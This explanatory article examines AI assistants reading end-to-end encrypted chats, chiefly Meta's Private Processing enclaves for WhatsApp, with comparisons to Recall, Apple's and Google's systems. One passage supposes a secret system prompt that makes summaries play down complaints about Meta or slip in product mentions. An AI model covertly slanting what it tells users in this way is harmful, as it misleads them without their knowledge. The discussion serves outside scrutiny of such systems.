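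Google told Android users in 2025 that from 7 July its assistant, Gemini, would be able to help them use Phone, Messages and WhatsApp, even if they had switched off the setting that saves their Gemini activity. According to Google's help pages, Gemini could send a WhatsApp message or start a call when asked, but could not read or summarise messages through that connection. Many people nevertheless took the announcement to mean that Gemini would start reading their WhatsApp chats. Gemini can receive a chat another way, if a user has it open and asks Gemini about what is on the screen. In response to criticism, Google said that when people switch the activity setting off, their Gemini conversations are not reviewed by humans or used to train AI.

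Microsoft's Recall goes further than either because it collects material before the owner asks a question. It saves a picture of the screen every few seconds on certain Windows computers and lets the owner search the pictures later. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, then postponed it after security researchers found that an early version left its database open to other software on the computer. The company released a revised version in April 2025.

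Signal responded a month later by blocking the pictures. Its Windows app now marks its window with a flag that video services use to stop people copying films, so Recall captures a blank space instead of the conversation. This setting is on by default, so it protects Bob's messages on Carol's computer without either of them doing anything. Carol can switch it off, and may need to if she uses a screen reader or magnifier, because the setting can interfere with them. Signal was unhappy with this solution and complained that Microsoft had given developers no proper way to keep an app out of Recall.

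### Signal's objection

Signal argues that its users want encryption to keep a conversation among the people in it, and that they sometimes want the conversation to disappear after a week. Recall can make another copy on the recipient's computer, where Signal's timer can't delete it. Someone who wants the conversation can then go after that copy instead of attacking the encryption. The sender can't prevent this by choosing a privacy-focused messaging app, because the copying happens on somebody else's machine.

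Whittaker, Signal's president, made a broader version of the argument at a conference in Austin in March 2025. An AI agent asked to find a concert, buy tickets and tell the user's friends needs the browser, a payment card, the calendar and the messaging app. Whittaker argued that this amounts to access across the whole system, and that a model powerful enough to do the job would almost certainly run on a company's servers. Messages that had been encrypted in transit would then leave the phone again in a form the company could read. She also objected to the loss of the barrier between apps and the operating system, which normally stops one app from freely accessing another's data.

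The makers reply that their users are in control. Microsoft made Recall opt-in, encrypts the pictures, keeps them on the computer and requires owners to confirm their identity before searching them. Owners can exclude particular apps, and a filter is supposed to catch passwords and card numbers. Apple relies on its mix of on-device processing and enclave servers. These measures help, and Recall is much safer than the version Microsoft first announced, but they mostly protect the device's owner against outsiders. Bob can't change the settings on Carol's computer, and her consent to Recall also covers his messages.

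Whittaker's claim that such agents nullify Signal's purpose is too strong for the local tools. Encryption still keeps everyone's conversations from the messaging company and from anyone who breaks into its servers. An archive on Carol's computer exposes her chats, which is bad for her friends but far less serious than a breach of the whole service. The claim is much more plausible if most phones come with an agent that sends chats to one company's ordinary servers. That company would then hold readable messages from a large share of the population, which end-to-end encryption was meant to stop. The claim therefore depends heavily on where the processing happens, though Bob's complaint about not being asked is the same in both cases.

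### Is this any worse than copying the chat into a chatbot?

Bob wouldn't find out if Carol pasted his messages into ChatGPT either, so anyone who objects to the "Summarize privately" button should be able to explain what problem it adds. Knodel and colleagues answer that a built-in feature makes the disclosure routine, but that is only part of the explanation.

When Carol uses the button to get a summary, she may not know what she is sharing, because people use summaries for messages they haven't read. The assistant may well receive Bob's news about the scan before she has had a chance to decide that it is too personal to share. To copy a message, she has to find and select it, so she will normally have some idea of what it contains and might leave out the part about the scan.

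Consulting the assistant becomes routine because pressing a button takes so little effort. Copying sixty messages on a phone is tedious, so people do it when they have a particular reason, such as an argument they want advice about. They can press a button every evening in every group they belong to, and the assistant then processes far more of other people's writing than anyone would have pasted.

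The button's one clear advantage is that it sends the messages somewhere safer. A pasted chat can sit in Carol's chatbot history, where the chatbot company can read it and may use it for training. Private Processing is supposed to prevent all of this. TechRound suggests that WhatsApp added suggested replies partly to give people less reason to switch to tools like ChatGPT. Bob is better off when Carol uses the button instead of pasting the conversation, but he is probably worse off when she uses it instead of just reading her messages, because an assistant then processes something that would have stayed on the members' phones. Both must happen, and WhatsApp's announcements give no usage figures to show which is more common.

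This defence doesn't apply to Recall. Users decide each time they paste a passage or ask for a summary of a batch of messages, but they decide on Recall only once, when they switch it on. After that, it covers everything that appears on the screen unless the owner or an app blocks it. If Carol turned Recall on last spring and reads the group in an unprotected app, Recall archives a picture of Bob's message about the scan as soon as she opens the chat, even if she would never have chosen to copy it.

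## How does a secure enclave process a private message?

Carol comes back to forty unread messages in the group, including Bob's about his scan, and taps "Summarize privately". A language model then has to process all forty, which it could do on her phone, on a server that handles only encrypted data, or in a secure enclave. Meta chose the enclave for WhatsApp.

### Why not on the phone, or on encrypted data?

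Encryption used to be easier to add because servers did little with the data. Matthew Green points out in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (Cryptography Engineering, 2025) that a server can store a backup or carry a message without reading it. To summarise a conversation, however, a computer has to process its text.

Carol's phone would be the safest place to run the model, but the model's parameters have to fit in the phone's memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, which is more memory than most phones have. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces this to 4 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Apple's on-device model had about three billion parameters when Knodel and colleagues described it in March 2025.

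A model of that size can summarise a short thread, as Apple's does. But WhatsApp also has to run on old and cheap phones, and Side Chat lets people ask almost anything about a conversation. Meta explains its choice only by saying that Private Processing is for cases where on-device processing is insufficient. Its white paper has no comparison with a phone-sized model, so it is hard to tell whether summaries need a server.

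Fully homomorphic encryption would let a server process a message without ever having the text in readable form. Given E(a) and E(b), the encrypted versions of two numbers, the server can compute E(a + b) and E(a × b) without having the key or learning a or b. A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so a server can in principle run the whole model this way.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user's device turns the text into numbers, encrypts them and sends them to a server with special keys that allow calculation but not decryption. The server runs the model and returns an encrypted result, which only the device can open. The server still learns how long the text is. The researchers assume that the server follows the procedure, because the encryption hides the messages but doesn't prove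 that the server ran the right model.

This method is slow because the usual scheme for language models can add, multiply and shift numbers, but can't directly compute the exponentials and divisions that a model also needs. Programmers have to replace these with long series of additions and multiplications. Each multiplication also uses up some of the encrypted data's capacity for further calculation, and restoring that capacity takes a slow operation called bootstrapping.

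Researchers often measure processing time on Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues' system took 366 seconds to read 128 tokens, perhaps eight short messages, on one H100, a graphics chip for data centres. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same input length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

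Writing an answer takes much longer, because the model produces one token at a time. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.2 minutes per token on one A100, an older chip, with 512 tokens of preceding text, and 6.8 minutes with about 8,000. At the faster rate, a 60-token summary for Carol would take more than five hours, not counting the time to process her messages. Accuracy is no longer the main problem, since in a simulation by Yu and colleagues the approximations made Llama-3-8B only about 1.6% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

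At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for the chip, each token costs about 17 cents and Carol's summary about $10. The estimate of $5,000 per word that Knodel and colleagues cited is therefore out of date, though it may have referred to a different model. Homomorphic encryption has become much cheaper, but summarizing forty messages would still take five hours, which is too slow to be practical.

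### Asking without giving a name

Version 3 of Meta's white paper, from October 2026, describes what happens to a request like Carol's. Her phone first has to show that it is running the real WhatsApp app without revealing whose phone it is. It does this with an anonymous credential, which is a bit like a cinema ticket in that the usher can tell it is valid but not who bought it. Each credential works only a limited number of times, so Meta can also stop anyone from overloading the servers.

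Meta issues the credentials, so it might try to mark them, for example by signing Carol's with a key it uses for nobody else. To prevent this, phones get the public keys for checking credentials from another company, Fastly. If Carol's credential doesn't match the published key, her phone can reject it.

The phone then wraps its request in two layers of encryption and sends it to a relay, which Fastly also runs. The relay receives Carol's IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection, but can't open either layer. It removes the address and forwards the request to Meta's gateway. The gateway opens the outer layer, checks the credential and picks a server based on region and how busy the servers are. It doesn't have Carol's address, and only the chosen enclave can open the inner layer.

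Under this arrangement, called Oblivious HTTP, Fastly knows who is asking and Meta knows which server will answer, but neither knows both. If they combined their records, they could probably work out that Carol had used Private Processing and which server she had reached. They still couldn't read her messages, and her phone hasn't sent any at this stage.

### What the processor and the graphics chip protect

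The server is in one of Meta's data centres. Normally, whoever runs a server can read everything in its memory. One physical machine often runs several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and are controlled by a program called a hypervisor. Each enclave in Private Processing is a virtual machine that the hardware shields from the hypervisor and its operators.

The main processor, made by AMD, contains a small security processor that creates a separate memory encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The main processor works on readable data internally and encrypts whatever it writes to main memory.

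A hypervisor that can't read an encrypted page of memory might still move it or put back an older copy, and so make the program misbehave. AMD's design therefore ties the encryption to the data's location in memory. The processor also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and checks this table when a program uses the memory. The hypervisor can still shut the virtual machine down, which would leave Carol without a summary but would not reveal her messages.

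The language model runs on an NVIDIA H100, a graphics chip that needs its own protection. The chip accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, exchanges data with the virtual machine through an encrypted channel, and locks the connections normally used for debugging. It also blocks access to its performance counters, because detailed figures on the chip's workload can reveal something about the data.

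### Building up the measurement

Carol's phone can't look inside the server, so it relies on a cryptographic fingerprint of the server's software, called a measurement. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint completely, and in practice nobody can write different software with the same fingerprint.

AMD's security processor takes the first fingerprint as the virtual machine starts. With H(x) for the fingerprint of x, it computes roughly

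launch digest = H(firmware, kernel, starter files, start-up settings)

where the kernel is the core of the operating system. The starter files contain the expected fingerprint of the main system files, and the virtual machine compares the two before it continues. If Meta altered the system files, they would no longer match. If it also altered the starter files to make them match, the launch digest would change. One short number therefore covers everything up to this point.

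The virtual machine next requests a signed report from the graphics chip on the chip's firmware and settings and compares it with reference values from NVIDIA. If they differ, the virtual machine shuts down.

Meta updates the application, the AI model and the model's instructions on different schedules, so it keeps them out of the launch digest. Instead, a loader within the system files checks the fingerprint of each one against a list and against a signed entry in an outside log. The loader can be trusted because the launch digest covers it. Once the application is running, Meta can't replace it without restarting the virtual machine, which prevents anyone from passing the check with one version and then swapping in another.

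### What the phone checks before it sends anything

When Carol's phone connects, the enclave creates a new pair of keys for the connection. It also collects the evidence about its software, and the security processor signs a report on that evidence. This signed report is the attestation, which WhatsApp checks before sending any messages.

| What the phone checks | What this guards against |
|---|---|
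| The signature traces back to AMD's root key, which the app already contains | An ordinary server posing as an enclave |
| The chip's firmware is recent enough | A genuine chip with known flaws |
| The chip's settings follow the rules in the app | An enclave with some protections switched off |
| The report includes a random number the phone has just sent | Someone reusing an old report |
| The report includes the fingerprint of this connection's public key | Someone passing on another machine's report |
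| An outside log has signed the software's fingerprints for this particular service | Secret changes, or software meant for another purpose |
| The log entries have not expired, and Meta has not revoked them | A return to an old version with known flaws |

Checking the connection's key prevents a dishonest server from using a real enclave's report to pose as that enclave. Suppose such a server passed Carol's phone a genuine report from a real enclave. The signature, firmware and software would all pass the phone's checks, but the phone would be about to send the messages to the wrong machine. Since the report is tied to a key whose secret half exists only in the real enclave, the phone would find that the keys don't match and stop.

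A chip's firmware version is also hard to fake. AMD's chip derives its signing key from both a secret fused into the hardware and its firmware version numbers. Updating the firmware changes the key, so a chip running old firmware can't sign as if it were up to date.

If a check fails, the phone should send nothing. But a successful check confirms only which software is running, so somebody has to examine that software to find out whether it handles the messages properly.

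Meta also writes the app that performs the checks, so a dishonest update could remove them. Knodel and colleagues note that users already rely on a messaging company to write an app that encrypts their messages correctly. With Private Processing, they must also trust the app to perform the checks, and trust a good deal of hardware and server software.

### From forty messages to a summary

The phone and the enclave now share a temporary key that nobody else has, and the phone sends the messages. In its 2025 description of the system, Meta promises that a summary request will contain only the messages the user asked the AI to summarise. All forty messages, including Bob's, are then readable inside the enclave. Encryption protects them in transit and in main memory, but the model works on plain text, which is why it can answer in seconds instead of hours.

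A program called the orchestrator receives the request and passes it to one or more models, which may run in other enclaves. Before sending them anything, the orchestrator checks their attestations, much as the phone checked the orchestrator's. Without this step, Carol's phone could verify the first machine, but her messages could then go to machines that nothing had verified. The phone also supplies the time and the oldest firmware version it will accept, and the orchestrator uses these if they are stricter than its own rules.

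Some of the models may classify the text instead of writing an answer. An outsider who could measure the traffic to such a model might guess the classification from the amount of data, even if they couldn't read it. Meta says it has designed the system so that the company can't observe those sizes. The classification is derived from the messages, so hiding it fits the strict meaning of the end-to-end encryption promise.

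The orchestrator assembles the summary, encrypts it and returns it through the relay or WhatsApp's ordinary chat servers, neither of which can read it. Carol's phone decrypts it and shows her the list.

### Why the phone sends the history again

Private Processing is stateless, meaning that it keeps none of a request's content after sending the answer. The orchestrator has no database and writes no messages to storage. Language models also cache intermediate results as they process text, and many services keep this cache for a while to answer follow-up questions faster. These results come from the user's text, so Meta has the model discard them at the end of each request.

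If Carol then asks, "What time is dinner?", her phone has to send the earlier conversation again, and the model has to read it from the beginning. If each exchange adds t tokens, the phone will have sent about

t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens after n exchanges. For ten exchanges of 200 tokens each, that comes to 11,000, compared with 2,000 if the server remembered everything. This is wasteful, but it means that someone who breaks into the server on Wednesday shouldn't find Carol's conversation from Tuesday.

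The temporary keys help with this too. If someone records Carol's encrypted traffic on Tuesday, hoping to steal the key later, the key should be gone by Wednesday. Meta also restarts the virtual machines regularly, and its engineers can't log in to them while they are in use. These protections depend on the software doing what Meta says it does, because the hardware would also run a program that saved every message.

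### Making it hard to single out one person

An attacker who could compromise only one server might try to steer a particular person's requests to it. *Non-targetability* is the goal that nobody can attack a chosen user without attacking the whole system. The credential and the relay are there largely to achieve it. If a request reaches Meta's gateway without identifying Carol as its sender, a corrupt employee can't easily route it to a compromised server.

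The relay has her address, so Fastly, or someone who had taken over its relay, could also try to divert her traffic to malicious enclaves. But her phone encrypts the request for Meta's gateway, and only the gateway has the key to open it. According to Meta, an attacker would have to steal that key and defeat the anonymous credentials as well.

Some features use the relay only to choose a server. The phone may then send its encrypted requests directly through Meta's network, and Meta may see the user's IP address. The white paper doesn't say which features do this. For these features, Meta relies on choosing randomly among a minimum number of servers and on strictly limiting retries. The retry limits presumably exist because an attacker could otherwise keep breaking the connection until the phone reached a compromised server.

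Suppose one server in a thousand is compromised in a way that the attestation doesn't reveal, and the system picks a server at random for each request. A single request from Carol has a 0.1% chance of reaching a compromised server. If she asks for one summary a day, the chance that at least one request will reach a compromised server within a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%.

So over time a compromised server may well receive some of Carol's messages. Anonymous routing stops the attacker from choosing when, and the request doesn't include her name. The messages may still identify her, because people in a group chat call each other by name and talk about where they live and work. The attacker could also collect all the messages that reach the server, from any user, and search them for something useful. Non-targetability is good protection for a journalist whom someone wants to spy on this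 week, but it does less for users as a whole.

### The limits Meta acknowledges

A large model may need several graphics chips at once. They exchange data over a connection called NVLink, which isn't encrypted on the H100 generation. Meta acknowledges that someone might intercept user data, or data derived from it, on this connection. It argues that the connection's high speed makes this difficult and that nobody currently sells equipment for doing it. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the connection, and Meta says it is evaluating solutions as they become available.

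The H100 also leaves its memory unencrypted. Meta's defence is that the memory sits inside the same package as the chip, moves data very quickly and locks when the chip resets. These features suggest that an attack would be expensive, which seems reasonable protection against a thief or a curious technician but is less reassuring against an organisation with a laboratory and plenty of time.

Secure enclaves can also leak information through side channels. Without reading the protected data, an attacker can infer something about it from the effects of the computation, such as its timing or its use of parts of the chip that programs share. AMD's protection isn't meant to stop some of these attacks, including certain ones that use the processor's shared cache. Meta says that other controls can compensate, and that programmers can sometimes write software whose behaviour doesn't depend on the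 secret data. That is harder for a language model than for a small encryption routine because there is much more code to check.

Meta also has to trust the companies that make the chips. AMD uses its keys to certify every enclave, so anyone who could misuse them might make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave. Meta excludes collusion with its hardware vendors from the threats it defends against. It does list a compromised supplier as a threat, but responds with general precautions such as hardening the software, monitoring the machines and hiding which user is on which server. None of these would let Carol's phone detect a false signature made with a real AMD key.

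Physical access is the most awkward of these limits. Meta encrypts main memory and guards its data centres, but it admits that defending against someone who can handle the machine is difficult. WhatsApp promises that Meta can't read the messages, yet Meta owns the building and employs the guards. Meta can store ordinary end-to-end encrypted messages indefinitely without being able to read them, but an enclave requires the readable text to exist on a machine in Meta's possession, even if only for a few seconds.

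### Is it still end-to-end encryption?

Knodel and colleagues say no. They call the two guarantees "incomparable", rather than simply calling enclaves weaker, because mathematics and hardware fail under different conditions. An enclave needs a sound design, and it needs every company in the supply chain to build and handle the chip properly, which good mathematics can't ensure. Encryption fails if someone solves the mathematical problem it relies on, however well the chip is made.

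They also point out that cryptographers have studied the widely used encryption methods for decades without finding a way to read the messages. Cryptographers don't consider a new method ready for use until it has had years of scrutiny. Enclaves are much newer, and researchers keep finding flaws in ones that companies already use. Some of those flaws have no complete fix. Homomorphic encryption is slow, but it offers the same kind of guarantee as E2EE.

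End-to-end encryption relies on hardware too. If Carol's phone is infected, encryption won't protect the group's messages, and Knodel and colleagues agree that the phone has to be secure. Using an enclave adds another requirement, because the summary is private only if the phones are secure, the encryption holds and the enclave works. Even if nobody can rank the two technologies in general, a conversation that goes through both has more ways to fail than one that stays on the members' phones. That supports Green's judgement on Cryptography Engineering that an enclave gives a weaker guarantee, at least for Carol's group.

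In its white paper, Meta describes Private Processing as a way to preserve "the same level of privacy" as end-to-end encryption and on-device processing, but acknowledges that it rests on different technology and needs different security guarantees. Meta fairly presents it as an improvement for cases where end-to-end encryption isn't possible.

The claim of "the same level" is harder to defend. It is plausible if it means that, when everything works, no Meta employee reads the messages. But the messages are not equally safe when something goes wrong, because a flaw in AMD's or NVIDIA's chips could expose a summary request but not messages that Meta only carries in encrypted form.

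Meta's white paper also blurs the distinction by describing the data as encrypted "end-to-end" between the phone and the Private Processing application, which makes the enclave one of the ends. That description is accurate for Carol's own question. But Bob wrote to the group, and a server in Meta's data centre isn't one of his intended recipients, even if Carol's phone has checked the server's software.

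## How can outsiders check what runs in the enclave?

Carol's phone confirms which software the enclave is running, but a person has to check whether that software handles Bob's message about his scan properly. That person needs a copy of the software, good reason to think it is what Meta runs, and the skill to understand it.

The phone runs its checks automatically on every connection. Security researchers can analyze only the parts of the software that Meta gives them. Carol can see a notice that a feature uses Private Processing, and she can export a report of her own requests. Like nearly everyone else, she depends on the phone's checks, which provide little assurance unless researchers have examined the software that the fingerprints identify.

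### Cloudflare's log

Meta could in principle run software that does what it says for most people and a second version, with a different fingerprint, for a few. A transparency log, a public record of software fingerprints that can be added to but not edited, is meant to let outsiders detect this. WhatsApp accepts an enclave's software only if an outside company, Cloudflare, has signed its fingerprint.

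When Meta releases a new version, it archives a copy and sends the fingerprint to Cloudflare. Cloudflare checks that the entry is unique, adds the time and the next number in a sequence, and signs the result. The enclave presents this signature whenever a phone connects. WhatsApp contains Cloudflare's public key, so the phone can check the signature by itself.

Researchers can fetch the latest entries and their submission times through Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor*, a public interface. Cloudflare built it to audit a different list, the keys that WhatsApp users' phones use to encrypt messages to each other. For that list, Cloudflare checks that entries are numbered consecutively and that no fingerprint appears twice, so a missing entry would leave a gap in the numbering.

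In a footnote to its white paper, Meta describes the record for Private Processing as "not a Merkle-tree-based transparency ledger but a simple log". A Merkle tree combines all the entries in a log into one short number, called the root. For four entries with fingerprints h₁ to h₄, and H(x) for the fingerprint of x, it is

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), and the phone computes the root. For a log of n entries, the proof needs about log₂ n fingerprints, or about 20 for a million entries. The operator can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged. Anyone who saved yesterday's root would notice if the operator had removed an old entry.

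Meta's simple log uses a signature instead of these proofs. The signature shows that Cloudflare signed a fingerprint at a certain time, but not that Cloudflare put it on the list that researchers read. If someone stole Cloudflare's signing key, or Cloudflare agreed to sign a special version for Meta and leave it off the list, Carol's phone would accept an unlisted version. The signer could reuse a real entry's number to avoid leaving a gap in the numbering. A researcher could catch this by comparing the signature Carol's phone received with the public list, but Meta doesn't describe the phone doing this automatically.

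A Merkle tree wouldn't completely solve this problem, because a dishonest operator could keep two trees and show Carol one root and researchers the other. But Carol and the researchers could detect this by comparing their roots, each a single number that covers the whole history, whereas with a simple log they have to compare the entries. The current log protects Carol if Meta acts alone, which is probably the main worry, but not if Cloudflare helps Meta or loses its key.

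Software can appear in either kind of log even if it is unsafe. If Meta logged a version that copied every message, phones would accept it until someone examined it and reported the problem.

### Expiry and revocation

Cloudflare's signature on an old version would still be genuine even if researchers had since found a serious flaw in the software. Meta therefore gives every logged item an expiry date based on how often it expects to replace that item. It releases a new base image for the virtual machines about once a week, and each one expires within weeks, while AI models can last for months.

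If Meta needs to withdraw something sooner, it adds it to a revocation list. Meta publishes the list every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each version is valid for 24 hours. The enclave has to include a valid list in the evidence it gives the phone.

Since the list comes from the server, a dishonest operator could withhold new editions and keep sending an old one, but the 24-hour limit restricts how long this can work. If Meta revokes a version at noon on Monday, any list issued before then expires by noon on Tuesday, and phones should then refuse to connect if the server still sends it.

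Expiry dates only work if nobody can set the clock back, so the enclave gets the time from an authenticated time service when it starts. It then counts forward using a counter in AMD's processor that the rest of the machine can't influence.

Meta also decides which images to revoke, and it revokes those it determines outsiders could exploit. If a researcher considers something a privacy flaw and Meta disagrees, the image stays in use until it expires, and Meta may keep the same behaviour in the next version.

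### What Meta opens to researchers

Meta logs fingerprints for five types of item. It gives what it calls eligible researchers access to three of them: binaries (programs in the form a computer runs), revocation lists, and the identities of authorised host machines. It keeps the other two, the models and the system prompts, private. A system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's request.

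Meta promises that the private part contains no code. This is a sensible limit, because the code determines where a message can go. For example, the base image includes the rules for which log entries may leave the enclave, so a researcher with the binaries can find out what those rules allow.

Meta logs the identities of the host machines it has authorised, so outsiders can see which ones it counts as its own. This matters because AMD's signature proves that a chip is genuine, but not that it is in one of Meta's data centres. Someone could buy a genuine chip and attack it at home. Trail of Bits lists this logging among the improvements Meta made in response to its audit.

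Researchers may not get the binaries straight away. Meta makes them available as part of its release process, but sometimes an update contains a security fix that another company has disclosed in confidence. Meta then waits until that company allows publication, typically within 90 days. With weekly releases, Meta could release a dozen newer images in that time, and the delayed one would probably have expired before any outsider saw it. Researchers could still expose a flaw afterwards, but that wouldn't help anyone whose messages the enclave had already processed.

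Meta also decides who is eligible and directs researchers to its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. Anyone Meta turned down could still read Cloudflare's log, but it is hard to learn much from a fingerprint without the software.

Some logged items don't fit neatly into the five types. They include thresholds for "integrity checks", an integrity database and a list of trending topics. *Integrity* is Meta's usual word for finding content that breaks its rules. These items may affect how the enclave classifies Bob's messages, but it is unclear whether researchers can inspect them.

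### The fingerprint of a secret prompt

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security firm's review of WhatsApp's summaries, confirms that Cloudflare logs the fingerprints of prompts as well as software. If the prompt for summaries were, to invent an example, "List the main points briefly and leave out small talk," the log would contain only a string of characters computed from that sentence.

The fingerprint is still useful. The enclave has to show that its prompt is one Meta has logged, so Meta can't use an unlogged prompt, even briefly. Outsiders can also see when Meta logs a new prompt. If the text becomes public, through a leak or a court case, anyone can compute its fingerprint and look for it in the log. Meta couldn't pass off a cleaned-up version as the original, because removing even one word would change the fingerprint.

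But the fingerprint doesn't reveal the prompt's instructions. When it changes, Meta may have corrected a comma or added a rule about which subjects to leave out, and outsiders can't tell which. A researcher could guess the wording and check it against the fingerprint, but the guess would have to match exactly, which is hopeless for a prompt of several pages. A logged fingerprint also doesn't prove that everyone gets the same prompt. Meta could log fingerprints for two prompts and use both, although its anonymous routing should make it hard to choose which one Carol gets.

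A bad prompt can do less damage than bad code. It can't open a new connection out of the enclave, though it could influence the web searches that some features let the model write. Mainly, a prompt affects what Carol reads. It could include instructions to play down complaints about Meta, or to mention a product whenever someone talks about dinner. There is no particular reason to think Meta's summary prompt does either, but outsiders can't rule it out from the fingerprint.

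In October 2026, hidden instructions for a Meta help chatbot leaked. The chatbot is a different system from Private Processing, so the leak isn't evidence about WhatsApp's prompts, but it illustrates how a company can steer an assistant's answers with instructions its users never see. If the leaked text had been a Private Processing prompt, researchers could have checked it against Cloudflare's log to find out whether it was genuine.

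Companies often keep prompts secret because they consider them valuable or think publishing them would help people get around their rules. Meta could partly meet both concerns by letting auditors read each prompt and publish a description of what it does. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditors, but that is better than having only a fingerprint.

### From source code to binary

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read fairly easily, and a tool called a compiler turns it into a binary, which is much harder to read. If Meta showed some source code to a researcher who already had the binary, the researcher would still need a way to check that the binary in Meta's data centre came from that code.

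With a reproducible build, anyone who starts from the same source code and uses the same tools gets exactly the same binary. The researcher can compile the source independently and check that

H(compiled source) = fingerprint in the log

If the two match, they can study the source and know that their conclusions apply to the software in use.

This is difficult because compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different results. The tools may insert the current time, process files in a different order or include the name of a folder on the programmer's computer. The program behaves the same way, but its fingerprint is completely different. The developers have to find and remove every such difference, which is especially laborious for Private Processing because its base image contains a whole operating system.

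Trail of Bits' audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), found that the lack of reproducible images "hinders third-party review". In a later article, the firm wrote that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility remained challenging. In its October 2026 white paper, Meta promises binaries that researchers can run in conditions close to those of the real service. Such binaries are useful for testing, but the promise doesn't cover rebuilding them from source.

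Researchers can still learn a lot from a binary, and they regularly find flaws in commercial software without seeing its source. Much of Private Processing is also open-source software, including the Linux kernel, the vLLM program for running language models, and start-up code from Google's Oak project. Researchers can compare these parts with the public versions, but Meta has modified some of them. Without reproducible builds, it takes a lot of work to tell a meaningful change from a harmless difference in compilation, which would help anyone trying to hide a flaw.

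As a partial substitute, Meta uses automated build systems that record where each component came from, and more than one person has to review changes. These measures should make it hard for a single rogue employee to insert malicious code. They don't help an outsider who doubts Meta, because Meta produces the records. Researchers have also proposed compiling software inside an enclave, so that the hardware can sign a statement linking the source to the binary. That would avoid the need for identical rebuilds, but people would have to trust the enclave that compiled the software.

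### What Carol can do with her report

Carol can export a report containing the messages her phone sent, the answers it received, and technical evidence about every enclave that handled them. The evidence includes the attestation, AMD's certificates, and Cloudflare's signature with its time and sequence number. The phone creates the report when she asks for it, and she chooses where to save it.

Carol won't understand the technical part of the report, but a researcher could check AMD's signatures, find the entry in Cloudflare's public list and, if eligible, get the binary from Meta and compute its fingerprint. If enough people did this occasionally, running an unlisted version would become risky. The reports are off by default, so probably few people have one, and someone who becomes suspicious later may have no record of earlier requests.

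The report Carol creates to prove that an enclave protected the group's messages contains those messages in readable form, including Bob's news about the scan. She should delete them from the report before giving it to a researcher, who can check the signatures without them.

For the same reason, the signatures can't confirm that the list of messages is complete. They cover the enclave's software and the connection, but the list comes from WhatsApp, so Carol is relying on the app to report truthfully what it sent.

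### How Apple does it

Apple's enclave system, Private Cloud Compute, gives outsiders considerably more to inspect than Meta's does. In *Private Cloud Compute*, from 2024, Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version within 90 days of logging it, for anyone to inspect. An iPhone sends a request only to servers whose software is in the log. Apple's log also has a tamper-proof structure, which Meta's lacks. But Apple maintains its log itself, whereas Meta has an outside company sign each entry. Ideally, a log would have both a tamper-proof structure and outside signatures.

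Apple also provides a research kit, described in its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Anyone with a suitable Mac and 16 gigabytes of memory can use it to download the server software, check that the log is consistent, and run or modify the software in a virtual machine. The kit comes with demonstration models, so it is better for studying how the system handles data than for testing the answers customers get. Apple publishes source code for some of the most important components and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* reported that an outside researcher had used the kit to find a flaw and received $150,000 for it.

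The case is good evidence for open tools, since Apple didn't have to select the researcher or invite him to look. It also shows that publishing software doesn't make it secure. Someone has to spend time examining it, and the reward gives people a reason to do so.

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests would go to Google's data centres. The servers there use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. According to Google Cloud, the companies developed open-source software together for the host machines.

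This gives users more companies to trust, but Apple has tried to arrange them so that one failure isn't enough to expose user data. For components that could leak this data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors. Suppose each vendor has a 1% chance of failing (an invented figure) and the failures are unrelated. If an attacker needs both to fail, the chance is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If either failure is enough, it is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Private Processing is closer to the second case, because AMD's processor and NVIDIA's graphics chip both handle readable messages, and a serious flaw in either could expose them.

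Apple also keeps a tamper-proof record of all the Google hardware in the system, which serves much the same purpose as Meta's log of host identities. Apple promised to publish every binary for the new servers and to let researchers use live servers in a special research mode. But it planned to phase in the protections over a summer preview and to give details of the research programme later in the year. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates a revision of Apple's security guide to 7 July. ConductAtlas also captured the new contents list, which covers the log, the research tools and a report that users can view on their devices. It is less clear how much of the promised access to the Google-hosted servers researchers have received.

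iPhone owners should at least know when this is happening. MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) describes a notice that asks for permission first. As with WhatsApp's summaries, the person who owns the phone gets the notice, and the people whose messages are on it do not.

### Google and Confer

When Google launched Private AI Compute, its enclave system for Gemini models, in November 2025, outsiders mostly had to rely on an auditor. Google wrote in its first technical brief that an outside firm had validated the design, and promised ways to verify it more deeply later. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes reviews that began in spring 2025 with the architecture and moved on to selected components. The full report includes the code for matching software to a transparency log, but notes several limitations in what the reviewers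 could cover.

*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google published a tamper-proof record of its server software, an updated brief and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to check the software before they send personal data. This brings Google closer to Apple and Meta, whose systems let the device check for itself instead of relying on an audit from the year before.

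Google also plans to let the system remember things between sessions. It would encrypt each user's stored data, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. Apple's revised guide lists an agent that keeps a limited amount of information between requests. Both changes will probably make the systems more useful and harder to check. Researchers already have to confirm that a system that is meant to store nothing deletes everything. If it has a memory, they also have to work out who can unlock the data, what happens when someone loses a phone, and whether deletion works.

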